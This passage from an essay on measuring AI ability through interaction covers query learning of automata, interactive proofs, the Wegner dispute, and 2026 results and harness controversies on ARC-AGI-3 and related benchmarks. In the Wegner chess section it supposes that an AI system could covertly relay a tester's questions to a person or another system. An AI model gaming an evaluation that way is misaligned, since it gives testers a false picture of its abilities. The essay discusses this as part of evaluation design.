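*Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) presents L\*, a method for working out an entire finite-state machine from two kinds of query. In a *membership query*, the learner asks how the machine responds to a particular sequence of inputs. In an *equivalence query*, the learner proposes a complete hypothesis about the machine and asks whether it is correct. If it isn't, the learner receives a *counterexample*, a sequence for which the hypothesis and the machine give different outputs. *A New Approach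 for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness* (2021) describes this arrangement as a game between a learner and a teacher.

Suppose a machine has one button and a lamp that is lit at the start and after every third press. The learner finds that the lamp is lit after no presses, and unlit after one press and after two. The simplest hypothesis is that the first press turns the lamp off for good. The teacher rejects this and gives three presses as a counterexample. One more press lights the lamp after two presses but not after one, so the machine must be in different states after one press and after two, even though the lamp is unlit both times. The learner adds a column to its table for the effect of one more press.

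| Presses so far | Lamp now | Lamp after one more press |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lit | Unlit |
| 1 | Unlit | Unlit |
| 2 | Unlit | Lit |
| 3 | Lit | Unlit |

The first three rows all differ, so the machine has at least three states. The fourth row matches the first, which suggests that the third press returns the machine to its starting state. The learner proposes a three-state machine, and the teacher accepts it.

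With more buttons, the learner repeats two checks, which *Lstar algorithm* sets out as a short program. If an input leads to a row unlike any state found so far, the learner adds a state. If two sequences have identical rows but the same further input leads to different results, the learner adds a column that separates them. Each counterexample reveals at least one more state, so for a machine with n states, the learner receives at most n − 1 counterexamples before it has the right answer.

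*A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness* introduces a newer method, L#, which looks directly for evidence that two states differ. The number of queries it needs grows in proportion to

kn² + n log m

where k is the number of different inputs, n the number of states and m the length of the longest counterexample. For two buttons, 100 states and counterexamples of up to 1,000 presses, the formula gives about 21,000. By contrast, if someone hands the learner a fixed collection of inputs and outputs, finding the smallest machine that fits them is an NP-complete problem. Nobody knows a method for such problems that stays fast in every case as they grow.

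The learner relies heavily on the teacher's counterexamples, however. For the silent combination lock, the learner would first propose a box that never opens, and the teacher's counterexample would contain the combination. Without equivalence queries, the learner would again have to try up to a million sequences. Angluin used an argument about passwords to show that no method can learn all such machines efficiently from membership queries alone, even when the learner knows a limit on the number of states.

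The kind of question a tester can ask therefore matters as much as the number of questions. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) compares six kinds of query, including one that asks whether everything the hypothesis accepts is correct. Someone testing a language model from outside can use only membership queries, which check one input at a time, because nobody can confirm a complete hypothesis about what the model will do. Testing many random inputs partly makes up for this by bounding the hypothesis's error rate on inputs drawn the same way, but it is very unlikely to find a particular combination of inputs.

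In 2018 Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav used L\* on small neural networks that judged whether strings of symbols followed a rule. In place of a teacher, they compared each hypothesis with a simplified version of the network's internal states, so they needed access to more than its inputs and outputs. The comparison exposed simple mistakes in networks that had scored almost perfectly on ordinary tests. For a large language model, a complete description of this kind would be far too big to produce or read. Random sampling of tokens is another obstacle, because a learner that treated one chance answer as fixed would infer a state that doesn't exist.

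A tester may not need a complete description, though. *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata* (2026) deals with a learner who is given two sets of sequences and wants the smallest machine that separates them, regardless of how it treats other sequences. This is closer to the position of a tester who wants to know which requests a system will refuse and doesn't care how it words its other replies.

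### A weak examiner and a strong prover

In an *interactive proof*, the idea that Shieber applied to the Turing test, the machine may be trying to deceive the tester and may be far more capable than the tester. *Private Coins versus Public Coins in Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser and Sipser, 1986) describes a *prover* with unlimited resources who tries to convince a *verifier* with limited ones. The verifier can toss coins, ask repeated questions and run quick checks on the answers.

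A well-known example concerns graphs, which are sets of dots joined by lines. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if you can turn one into the other by moving its dots around with the lines still attached. A square and a triangle with a tail both have four dots and four lines, but they are not isomorphic, because the square contains no triangle. Large graphs are harder to compare, because even 20 dots can be matched with 20 others in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways. A prover can show that two graphs are isomorphic by writing down the right matching for the verifier to check, but nobody knows a form of short written proof that works for every pair that is not isomorphic.

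A conversation can do what the written proof cannot:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. The verifier shuffles the dots of that graph at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover replies with which of the two graphs it came from.
4. The verifier checks the reply against the coin.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, the shuffled copy matches only one of them, and a prover with enough computing power will always answer correctly. If they are isomorphic, a shuffled copy of one looks the same as a shuffled copy of the other, so a dishonest prover can only guess. The chance of guessing correctly in all k rounds is 2⁻ᵏ, or about one in a million for 20 rounds.

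The prover's reply carries only one bit per round, half as much as the answer to a four-option question. The verifier doesn't need to know how to tell the graphs apart. Someone who can't taste the difference between two wines could use the same method to test a person who claims they can.

Without the coin, the prover could predict every question and write out the whole conversation in advance, so the exchange could prove only what a written document could. Keeping the coin secret matters less. Goldwasser and Sipser showed that every proof with secret coins can be replaced by a slightly longer one in which the prover sees each toss as it happens, but not before. A benchmark with published questions fails this condition because its questions can be known in advance.

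In 1990 the cryptographer Adi Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE, which shows how much such conversations can prove. IP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which an interactive proof can establish every "yes" while the verifier's work stays within a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way, however long it takes. One example is whether the next player in a game of Hex can force a win, on a board of any size. A strong prover could use a conversation of manageable length to convince a weak verifier that the player can force a win, whereas a written proof would seem to need an answer to every possible line of play.

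Shamir built on a method for checking sums that Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan had just discovered. Let

p(x, y) = 3x + xy + 1

and suppose that the prover claims to know the total of p over the four cases in which x and y are each 0 or 1. The true total is 1 + 1 + 4 + 5 = 11. The verifier could easily add this up, but with 100 variables there would be 2¹⁰⁰ cases.

The verifier first asks for the total over y alone, as a formula in x. The correct formula is 7x + 2. Its values at x = 0 and x = 1 are 2 and 9, which add up to the correct total of 11. A prover who falsely claimed a total of 12 would have to give a different formula, such as 8x + 2, whose values add up to 12. The verifier then picks a random value for x, say 50, and asks the prover to justify the formula's value there. The false formula gives 402 and the true one gives 352, so the prover now has to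 defend a new false claim with one fewer variable. When no variables remain, the verifier computes p at the chosen numbers and checks the result against the prover's last claim.

Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false formula agrees with the true one for at most one value of x. If the verifier picks x at random from a million numbers, a liar has at most a one-in-a-million chance of escaping detection in each round. Shamir's proof uses curves, which can cross more often, but the verifier can compensate by picking from a larger range.

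This result carries over to neural networks better than the others do. The guarantee against bluffing holds for any prover, so it doesn't matter how large the network is or that it chooses tokens randomly. If the network sometimes makes mistakes, the verifier can run 100 rounds of the graph test and require at least 90 correct answers. A guesser would get that many right less than once in 10¹⁶ attempts.

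The method has demanding conditions, however, and a benchmark called an "interactive proof" doesn't necessarily meet them. The verifier must be able to state the problem in exact mathematical terms, and nobody knows how to do that for whether a business plan is sound. An honest prover may also need enormous computing power. If a language model fails the graph test, the graphs may be isomorphic, or they may be different and the model too weak to tell.

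### The dispute over Wegner's claim

In 1997 Peter Wegner, a computer scientist at Brown University, made a much broader claim, that interaction is more powerful than algorithms. He used "algorithm" to mean a procedure that receives all its input at the start and turns it into an output. The standard mathematical model is the Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a tape and accepts nothing from outside while it computes. Wegner argued that no algorithm could drive home from work, because a driver has to respond to traffic along the way. He also argued that an algorithm could not by itself determine the balance a bank reports to a customer, because the balance depends on later deposits and withdrawals. More formally, he argued that someone outside the machine can extend any finite record of inputs, and that there are too many infinite sequences of inputs to list.

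Wegner and his colleague Dina Goldin restated the claim in 2006, and Fortnow replied that year in a blog post, *Principles of Problem Solving*. He accepted that the original Turing machine doesn't model interaction, but pointed out that it can simulate machines that interact, just as it can simulate machines with several processors. A Turing machine can compute the next response from a record of everything that has happened so far, and run again on the longer record when more has happened. Interaction with a computable environment therefore makes no new functions computable.

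Some of Fortnow's readers were less polite, and one compared Wegner's argument to complaining that a Turing machine can't dry hair. Goldin answered that she and two colleagues had published formal proofs about "persistent Turing machines", which minimally extend Turing machines to model interaction. She also noticed that some critics called the work trivial while others called it wrong, and took this as a sign that neither group had seen all of it. *Feedback on Wegner Paper*, from a University of Edinburgh course, finds fault with all of Wegner's arguments but credits him with a good idea.

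The two sides meant different things by "more powerful". Fortnow meant able to compute something no Turing machine can, and Wegner did not show that interaction makes this possible. Wegner meant the range of things a machine can do while connected to a world it doesn't control. His claim is reasonable in that sense, but it doesn't overturn the theory of what is computable, as he thought it did.

Another reader explained the practical difference with a cross-examination. A lawyer may choose each of 20 questions after hearing the last answer, or may have to write them all down beforehand. In principle, a written plan could provide for every course the conversation might take. If all the answers are yes or no, and each course needs its own questions, the plan contains

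1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁹ = 1,048,575

questions, of which the lawyer who can listen needs to think of only 20.

Wegner also described how someone who knows nothing about chess can play two masters at once, taking White on one board and Black on the other, by copying each master's moves to the other board. The masters are really playing each other, so the novice wins one game and loses the other, or draws both. To each master, the novice appears to play expert chess. An AI system with internet access could similarly pass a tester's questions to a person or another system. The tester would then learn from good answers what the system and its helper can do together, but perhaps nothing about what the system can do alone.

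Language models fit Fortnow's description closely, since the harness typically sends the model the conversation so far at each turn. A tester could therefore turn any moment of a conversation into a static test by supplying the record up to that point. But the tester would need to know which record to supply, and that depends on what the model did earlier and how people or the world responded. Often the tester can't find this out without letting the interaction run.

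## Learning by interaction through a small text channel

Interaction doesn't require a wide interface. The combination lock that clicks reveals only one bit per attempt, yet someone who listens can open it after at most 20 failed attempts. Researchers have built tests of AI systems on the same principle, in which the system has to discover something it can't know at the start and each action returns only a little information.

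### Forty bits of answers

A situation puzzle is a short story that makes no sense until the listener learns a missing fact. In a well-known example, a man asks a barman for a glass of water, the barman points a gun at him, and the man thanks him and leaves. The man had hiccups, and the fright cured them. Players look for the explanation by asking yes-or-no questions, such as whether the man was thirsty.

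In *Interactive Benchmarks*, Yue, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave six language models 46 puzzles of this kind. Another model acted as judge. It was given the explanation and could answer questions only with "yes", "no", "both" or "irrelevant", where "both" meant that part of the question was true and part false. Each player had 20 rounds and could use each one to ask a question or to propose an explanation, which the judge marked correct or incorrect.

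There are four possible replies, so each round gives the player at most two bits and a whole game at most 40, the amount stored in five characters of ordinary computer text. The channel is narrow in only one direction, since the player can word its questions as it likes. But the player learns nothing about the hidden facts from its own questions, so everything it learns beyond the story must come from those 40 bits.

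The researchers first had the models explain each story without asking any questions, and all six scored 0%. A model that had read the hiccups puzzle would have answered it at once, so these scores are good evidence that the models didn't remember the puzzles. The scores are otherwise unsurprising, because the researchers had chosen stories that leave the explanation open. When the models could ask questions, Gemini-3-flash solved 14 of the 46 puzzles (30.4%), GPT-5-mini solved eight and Qwen3-max solved two.

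The version without questions therefore doesn't suffice for this ability, in the sense defined earlier, because it gives the same score to models that differ in it. A few dozen bits were enough to separate them. A model gains little from extra questions if it can't use the answers to improve its guess, and only some models did better with more rounds. When the limit went from five rounds to 20, Gemini-3-flash rose from 17.4% to 30.4% and DeepSeek-v3.2 from 4.3% to 15.2%, while Kimi-k2 and Qwen3-max hardly changed.

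The exact ranking is less certain. First and second place differ by only six puzzles, a gap that could be due to chance. Using a different model as judge also changed the scores, though it rarely changed the order of the players. None of the six players is among the strongest models of late 2026.

The Trust Game, another test in the study, is even narrower. In each round, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect, so each choice carries one bit. The model has to infer from these choices what sort of opponent it faces. If both players cooperate, each gets two points, and if both defect, neither gets any. A player who defects against a cooperator gets three points and the cooperator loses one. The game may end at random after any round. Qwen3-max, the worst of the six models at the puzzles, had the best average, at 1.867 points a round. Only Qwen3-max and GPT-5-mini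 did better than a fixed rule of cooperating until the opponent first defects and always defecting after that, which earned 1.811. The margins are small, but the reversal suggests that skill at one kind of interaction is weak evidence of skill at another.

### Asking questions or trying again

A model that asks questions uses computing time that it could have used for further attempts. Yue and colleagues compared asking questions with making more attempts on 52 hard mathematics problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions. In one condition, the model could ask a judge with a reference solution whether an intermediate claim was true. In the other, it independently wrote between one and eight complete solutions and got credit if any was right. The researchers chose the number of solutions so that each model would write about the same amount of text in both conditions.

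With the judge, Grok-4.1-fast solved 76.9% of the problems, GPT-5-mini 73.1% and Kimi-k2 34.6%. Repeated attempts without the judge scored roughly 20% to 50% lower. The judge helps because a mistake in the second line of a solution invalidates everything after it. A model that asks about that line can abandon it immediately, while a model working alone may write another two pages before it finishes with a wrong answer.

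The researchers infer that repeated sampling underestimates what models can do in practice. This goes too far, because the equal budgets cover only the text the players wrote. The judge has the answer, so its replies can give a player information that no number of independent attempts would provide. If the answer were a whole number below 1,000 and the judge accepted questions about its size, a player could find it with ten yes-or-no questions, without doing any mathematics. The budgets were also only roughly equal. Grok-4.1-fast wrote about a third more text in an average interactive run than in the single attempt the researchers compared it with.

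The result does show that models can make good use of sparse corrections, which matters if they will work with an expert, but it doesn't measure how well they find their own mistakes. The study calls these tests "interactive proofs", a term that in complexity theory describes a weak examiner questioning a powerful machine. Here, the machine questions an examiner who already has the solution.

### Games without instructions

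Unlike in the situation puzzles, players of ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games, aren't told what to look for. They have to find out what the controls do, what the rules are and what counts as winning. The ARC Prize Foundation (ARC Prize), a nonprofit that designs tests to compare how AI systems and people learn, released the games in March 2026. In the two earlier ARC-AGI tests, which were static, the system saw a few pairs of coloured grids and had to infer the rule that turned one grid of each pair into the other.

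The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) sets out how a game works:

1. The player receives a frame, which is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. People see a picture, and the models receive the grid as text.
2. The player takes one action. Depending on the game, the options may include five keys, an undo command and a click on any cell.
3. The game returns a new frame, or a short sequence of frames if something moves. Nothing else changes until the player acts again.
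4. When the player meets the winning condition, which no one has stated, the next level begins.

The prompt contains the text "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and a request for the model's next action. A frame can carry at most 16,384 bits, about as much as a page of text, and most of it usually repeats the previous frame. An action carries about 12 bits if the player can click anywhere, and fewer than three if the game uses only keys.

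*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a preview version of one of the games, ls20. The arrow keys move a block around the grid. To finish the first level, the player has to use an object that changes the shape of a key until the key opens the exit. Nothing on the screen identifies the key or the exit. The second level adds pellets that refill a limited supply of moves, the third gives the key a colour that also has to match, and by the eighth the player can see only part of the board. A player who got through the first level by luck, without noticing what the object does, will probably get stuck soon afterwards.

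The designers left out words, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". A player needs only very basic ideas, such as that objects persist, one shape can be inside another, things fall or bounce, and some things pursue goals. To keep players from succeeding by luck, the designers aimed for levels that random play would solve no more than once in 10,000 attempts, although they allowed some first levels, which serve as tutorials, to be easier. Random play beats the first level of ls20 once in 355 attempts.

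### Counting actions against a human baseline

A player can complete a level without understanding it. Rudakov and colleagues wrote a program for the preview games with no language model and no training. It treated each distinct frame as a state, recorded where every action led, and then headed for the nearest untried action. Its record is much like the table of states that a learner builds for a finite-state machine, and the method works because the same action in the same state always has the same result. In full runs, the program solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels. With a limit of 4,000 actions per game, it solved ten levels of the three private games. A program that chose its actions at random solved six, and a language-model agent solved five.

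That was in 2025, and it partly explains why the final version counts actions. For each level that a system completes, the score is

S = (h / a)²

where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number that the system took. There is also a small, capped bonus for beating the baseline. A system that needs 100 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 1% for the level, and one that needs 20 gets 25%. Private reasoning doesn't count as an action, however long it lasts. Testers stop a run when it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so a program that tries everything rarely gets far.

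Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5, out of a total of 15. A system that matches the baseline on the first three levels and fails the fourth scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. If it took twice as many actions on each of those levels, it would score 10%.

The meaning of these percentages depends on h. ARC Prize recruited members of the public in San Francisco and paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. Ten people tried each game, and a game could enter the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level. For each level, h is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, or the higher of the two middle results if an even number of people did.

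Humans can solve 100% of the games, as ARC Prize often says, in the sense that at least two people out of ten solved each one. A typical person wouldn't necessarily score 100%, since people who gave up on a level don't affect its baseline. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI has a commercial interest in a low human figure, but we would expect an average well below 100% given how ARC Prize chose the baseline.

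### From under 1% to 62.7%

ARC Prize published 25 of the games as a demonstration and keeps the other 110 private. It tests commercial models on 55 of the private games, which it calls semi-private because it has to send them to the companies' servers. At the release in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on this set, 0.50%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20% and xAI's Grok-4.20 scored 0.10%.

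The scores then rose quickly. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of 7.8% by July, when Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's next model scored 62.7% with the same kind of minimal harness.

The replays give some idea of how Astra did it. It kept notes in its own shorthand as it played. In one game with adjustable coloured bars, an entry recorded which cell to click to shorten a particular bar, and another listed, in order, three changes to make to two of the bars. Nobody had given Astra these rules, so it had to infer them from what happened when it acted, and the notes let it use them later.

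ARC Prize had expected efficiency to remain a weakness of AI systems even after they could finish the games. But with a second harness that gave it more memory, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize now describes a nearly all-or-nothing pattern in which a leading model, once it has worked out a game's rules, plays about as efficiently as people do.

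Frames of coloured cells and a few possible actions let a tester observe how a model explores, discovers rules and pursues an unstated goal, without a camera, a robot or a live website. But how well the model appears to do these things depends heavily on what it can remember from one action to the next.

### What the model remembers between moves

Most leading models write private reasoning before their visible reply. In July, OpenAI reported that ARC Prize's harness deleted this reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its earlier moves and the brief notes that went with them, but not the reasoning behind them, so each move was like taking over a stranger's half-finished game.

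The harness also removed the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record could hold no more than about 42 frames. The sixth level of one public game, vc33, takes people about 50 actions, so the harness could remove the level's first frames before the model finished the level.

OpenAI changed two settings. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning in the record from one turn to the next, and compaction replaces a long record with a summary instead of cutting off its beginning. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

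The headline scores of 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 don't show that GPT-5.6 Sol had overtaken Claude, because OpenAI's figure comes from the public games and Anthropic's from the official test, and the harnesses differed too. It is also unclear which set is harder. The paper describes the public games as easier than the private ones, but according to ARC Prize's published testing policy, they are harder than the semi-private set. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol, at least, scored higher on the public games than on the official test.

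OpenAI was also reporting on its own product, but ARC Prize found a similar effect when it tested Astra on the semi-private games in September. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model writes in its visible replies. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory features, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. The table gives the scores, and the costs to the nearest thousand dollars, at each setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it replies.

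| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

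The score depends strongly on effort with the Standard harness, but hardly at all with the Provider Adapter. This would make sense if the Standard harness forces the model to work out much of the game again at every move, since a model that thinks for longer can recover more of what it had worked out before. It would also explain why the Provider Adapter's better scores cost less. On the combinations of game and effort setting that Astra solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast.

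The top row is odd, because with the Standard harness Astra did twice as well with no reasoning effort as with low effort. Perhaps a model without private reasoning works things out in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, while a model on low effort does some of that work in private and then loses it. ARC Prize doesn't explain the result, and its policy is to report a single run, so chance may have played a part. The row also suggests that retained reasoning can't account for the whole effect. If "none" means there was no private reasoning to retain, the rise from 35.2% to 96.7% must have come mainly from something else, presumably the better handling of long records.

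### Whether the July and September scores are comparable

The rise from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for Astra is evidence of a better model only if the harness stayed the same. Published descriptions of the harness match on the main points. In April, *ARC-AGI-3* quoted a prompt telling the model that its entire reply would carry over to the next turn. In July, OpenAI described a record of moves and visible notes without the private reasoning. In September, ARC Prize described notes that the model chooses to keep. Neither the September post nor ARC Prize's harness documentation, *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, announces a change.

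The comparison is therefore probably fair, though these descriptions don't rule out a change to a detail such as the 175,000-character limit. ARC Prize has clearly changed what it reports. In the spring it said that its official leaderboard would use no harness, meaning no special software beyond a common prompt. It now publishes labeled results from both harnesses.

### A common interface or the system as people use it

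ARC Prize argues for a minimal common interface partly because it makes scores comparable. If each company supplies its own memory software, a difference between two scores may come from the software rather than the models. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* recounts how a comparison of 99.9% against 7.8% spread after Astra's launch, including through TNW's own coverage. Those two scores came from different harnesses, and the comparison the test supports is 62.7% against 7.8%.

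A harness can also contain part of the solution. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize released one that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human players' moves. Researchers at Duke University who had seen three of the games built a less extreme one, which lets a model search its own history with Python code. In a variant of another game, TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without this harness and 97.1% with it. In yet another game, BP35, it scored 0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize concludes that scores with such a harness measure how well its designers anticipated the games, and says that a future general intelligence shouldn't need that kind of help. Deciding what to write down is arguably part of learning, and the Standard harness tests it directly.

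OpenAI argues that a test should resemble the conditions in which people use the model. It trains and sells its models to keep their private reasoning, so removing that reasoning produces failures that a customer would never see. The TR87 result also supports this argument, because it shows that a 0% score under the plain harness didn't mean the model couldn't read the grids or play the game.

Another point in OpenAI's favour is that human players could remember their thoughts from one key press to the next, although ARC Prize says it tries to give people and AI systems the same test. The Standard harness also restricts some models more than others, since a model that reasons mostly in its visible replies loses less than one that reasons in private. According to The Decoder, the dispute was partly about whether ARC Prize had reached OpenAI's model through an older connection that lacked features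 Anthropic's already offered. A common interface can therefore put one company's models at a disadvantage unrelated to their ability to learn, which is the kind of distortion that measurement invariance excludes.

François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, rejects harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general-purpose settings that every customer can use. He acknowledges that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but thinks this is tolerable if testers report the settings and the cost.

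This seems right, because a general memory feature gives the model no information about the rules of any game. The Provider Adapter result is therefore better evidence of whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game of this type, and most of the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% looks like false failure. The Standard harness is better for measuring how much Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, because it is the one on which ARC Prize has tested both models. TNW objects that an assembled system scored 99.9%, while the product on sale is a model. But it also says that any developer can use these features, so a customer can buy the assembled system too.

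Results from custom harnesses are harder to interpret. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in the official test but cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia. Such a result shows that the model and the harness can do the task together. To find out how much the harness contributed, a tester would have to try it on games its designers had never seen.

### How the players learn, and what the games leave out

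A sequence of moves may not reveal how a player learned. Someone who pushes the same block five times may be running an experiment, carrying out a plan or persisting in a mistake. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) asked people to think aloud while playing the 25 public games, and collected 144 successful games from 64 participants. They compared these with the published reasoning from 119 successful runs by language models with custom harnesses.

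People described a rule only roughly at some point in half of their games, for example by saying that an enemy was following them, while models did so in 14.3% of their runs. The models' records also contained exact descriptions, one of which listed a patrolling enemy's route as five coordinates and gave the number of moves in a round trip. Both groups tested hypotheses, but people more often explored without one. People corrected 11 of their 15 mistaken beliefs about the rules and models corrected 451 of 593, about three-quarters in each case. The totals aren't comparable, because people leave many of their thoughts unspoken. GPT-5.6 Sol also did much of the labelling, although the researchers checked samples of it.

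The study suggests that similar scores can come from different ways of learning. A precise rule is more useful than a rough one while the game stays the same, but a rough one might work better if the game changed. Liu and colleagues note that models with good harnesses now come close to perfect scores on the public games, and they propose new games whose rules contradict familiar expectations or become clear only after a player has gathered evidence for a long time.

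Harder rules wouldn't change the format. In ARC-AGI-3, an action that worked once will work again in the same situation, the game waits while the player thinks, and completing a level confirms that the player has found the right goal. A shopkeeper who raises the price of honey has none of these advantages. When ARC Prize announced Astra's results, it said the benchmark has "deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals" and doesn't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

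## Closed problems, open problems and unsolved problems

Players of ARC-AGI-3 have to discover the goal of each game, but the designers chose it in advance, and the program detects a win. Each game is a *closed problem* because someone fixed the goal, the permitted moves and the test of success before work began, even though the player doesn't know them all. In an *open problem*, the solver has to work out the goal, the relevant facts or the test of success during the work. Mathematicians use "open problem" for any question that nobody has answered. Here such a question is *unsolved*, and it may be closed or open.

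### Where the distinction comes from

In the 1960s the psychologist Walter Reitman studied what he called ill-defined problems. One of them was composing a fugue, a piece of music in which several voices take up the same theme in turn. Someone told to write a fugue isn't given its theme, length or mood. The composer chooses these while composing, and each choice limits the later ones.

Herbert Simon, an economist who helped to found AI research, discussed this subject in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973). In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, Roitblat (2025) summarises Simon's conditions for a well-structured problem, which needs a definite test for any proposed solution, a description of the start, the goal and every state in between, and a set of possible moves. A chess puzzle meets these conditions, but designing a house, one of Simon's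 examples, does not. A client who asks for a comfortable house hasn't said what would count as one, and the architect can choose from countless layouts and materials.

Simon thought that architects cope by turning the open problem into a series of closed ones. For instance, an architect can turn the need for heating into a problem with a clear test, such as keeping every room at 20°C on the coldest day of the year within a certain budget. At any moment the architect is working on something fairly well defined, but it remains open which problem to take up next and whether the solutions fit together. If the client later asks for bigger windows, the heating may no longer be adequate.

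Some problems resist this treatment. The planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber called them wicked problems in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), giving poverty as an example. People disagree about whether poverty comes mainly from low wages, bad schools or poor health, and each diagnosis leads to a different policy. The planner's work is never finished. Every attempt also changes people's lives, so nobody can return to the start and try something else.

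Whether a problem is closed is a separate matter from whether anyone has solved it.

| | Someone knows the answer | Nobody knows the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Closed** | Can either player force a win at draughts? | Can either player force a win at chess? |
| **Open** | How could Victorian London stop cholera? | How should Venice adapt to a rising sea? |

In 2007 computer scientists proved that neither player can force a win at draughts. The question about chess is similar, but chess has far too many positions for the same method. In the early 1850s most doctors blamed cholera on bad air, so Londoners didn't know which facts about the victims mattered. The solution turned out to be keeping sewage out of the drinking water. Roitblat asks whether it is better to raise Venice or to put barriers across the entrance to its lagoon. Venice has built the barriers, but people can still disagree about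 whether they solve the problem, as is typical of problems in the bottom row.

### Can a narrow test contain an open problem?

Narrow tests arguably reach only closed problems, because a test with one question and one answer needs a task that the tester can write down and an answer that someone can check. To turn the house design into such a test, the tester would have to state what the client wants, since the system can't ask. Finding that out is a large part of the architect's job, so the tester would have done that part for the system. The tester would also have no answer key, because the standard for a good house emerges during the design. A system could therefore pass every narrow test and still be unable to structure a problem for itself.

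One objection is that a description of a problem is itself a piece of writing, and experts can judge it. A tester could give a system the client's first letter and ask what an architect should find out and which decisions should come first. Experienced architects could then grade the replies. Experts already grade difficult written work without an answer key. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes First Proof, a project in which 30 referees reviewed 39 mathematical proofs by AI systems. Two or three referees assessed each proof for novelty, exposition and citations as well as correctness. Architects would probably agree with each other less often than mathematicians do, so the test would just need more of them.

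This objection refutes the claim that nobody can check an answer to an open problem. But it doesn't fully answer Simon, who holds that the architect keeps structuring the problem until the design is finished. A written plan shows how a system would begin, but not whether the system would notice, three weeks later, that the new windows had ruined the heating.

Another objection is that a tester can set a question that someone has already settled in private. First Proof used problems that its contributors had solved in their own research, but whose proofs they had not published. The contributors knew that each problem was solvable and roughly how hard it was, and the AI systems couldn't look up the answer. The same approach works for open problems, because a scientist who has spent months on a question can often recognise a good answer, even one that differs from their own.

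If a question has already been answered privately, part of the work has been done for the system, because someone noticed the question and decided it was worth asking. Answering a research question also usually requires running experiments, for which a system needs much more than a text box. So the original argument is too strong. A narrow test can include parts of an open problem, especially how to frame it at first, if experts are available to grade the answers. But it can't show how a system revises that framing when the work goes badly.

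### Unsolved problems that a computer can check

A problem can count as closed even if no expert knows the answer. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester runs a website that lists 1,217 problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that 652 of them were still unsolved.

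An unsolved question can still be easy. The mathematician Terence Tao warned in The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*, published in January, that nobody had seriously studied many of Erdős's easier questions. Several times, an AI system had "solved" a question whose solution was already in print.

Bloom therefore picked the unsolved questions he considered the most difficult and interesting. He and Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI turned them into a benchmark of 68 conjectures. Bloom included only conjectures that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human settled them.

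One of the 68 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. It concerns sets of *n* positive whole numbers in which no two selections have the same total. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} is an example, and its largest number is 8, which is half of 2⁴. The set {3, 5, 6, 7} is another, with a largest number of only 7. Erdős asked whether the largest number in such a set is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Nobody knew the answer for 95 years, but the problem was closed all along, because the statement is either true or false and the rules of logic determine what counts as a proof.

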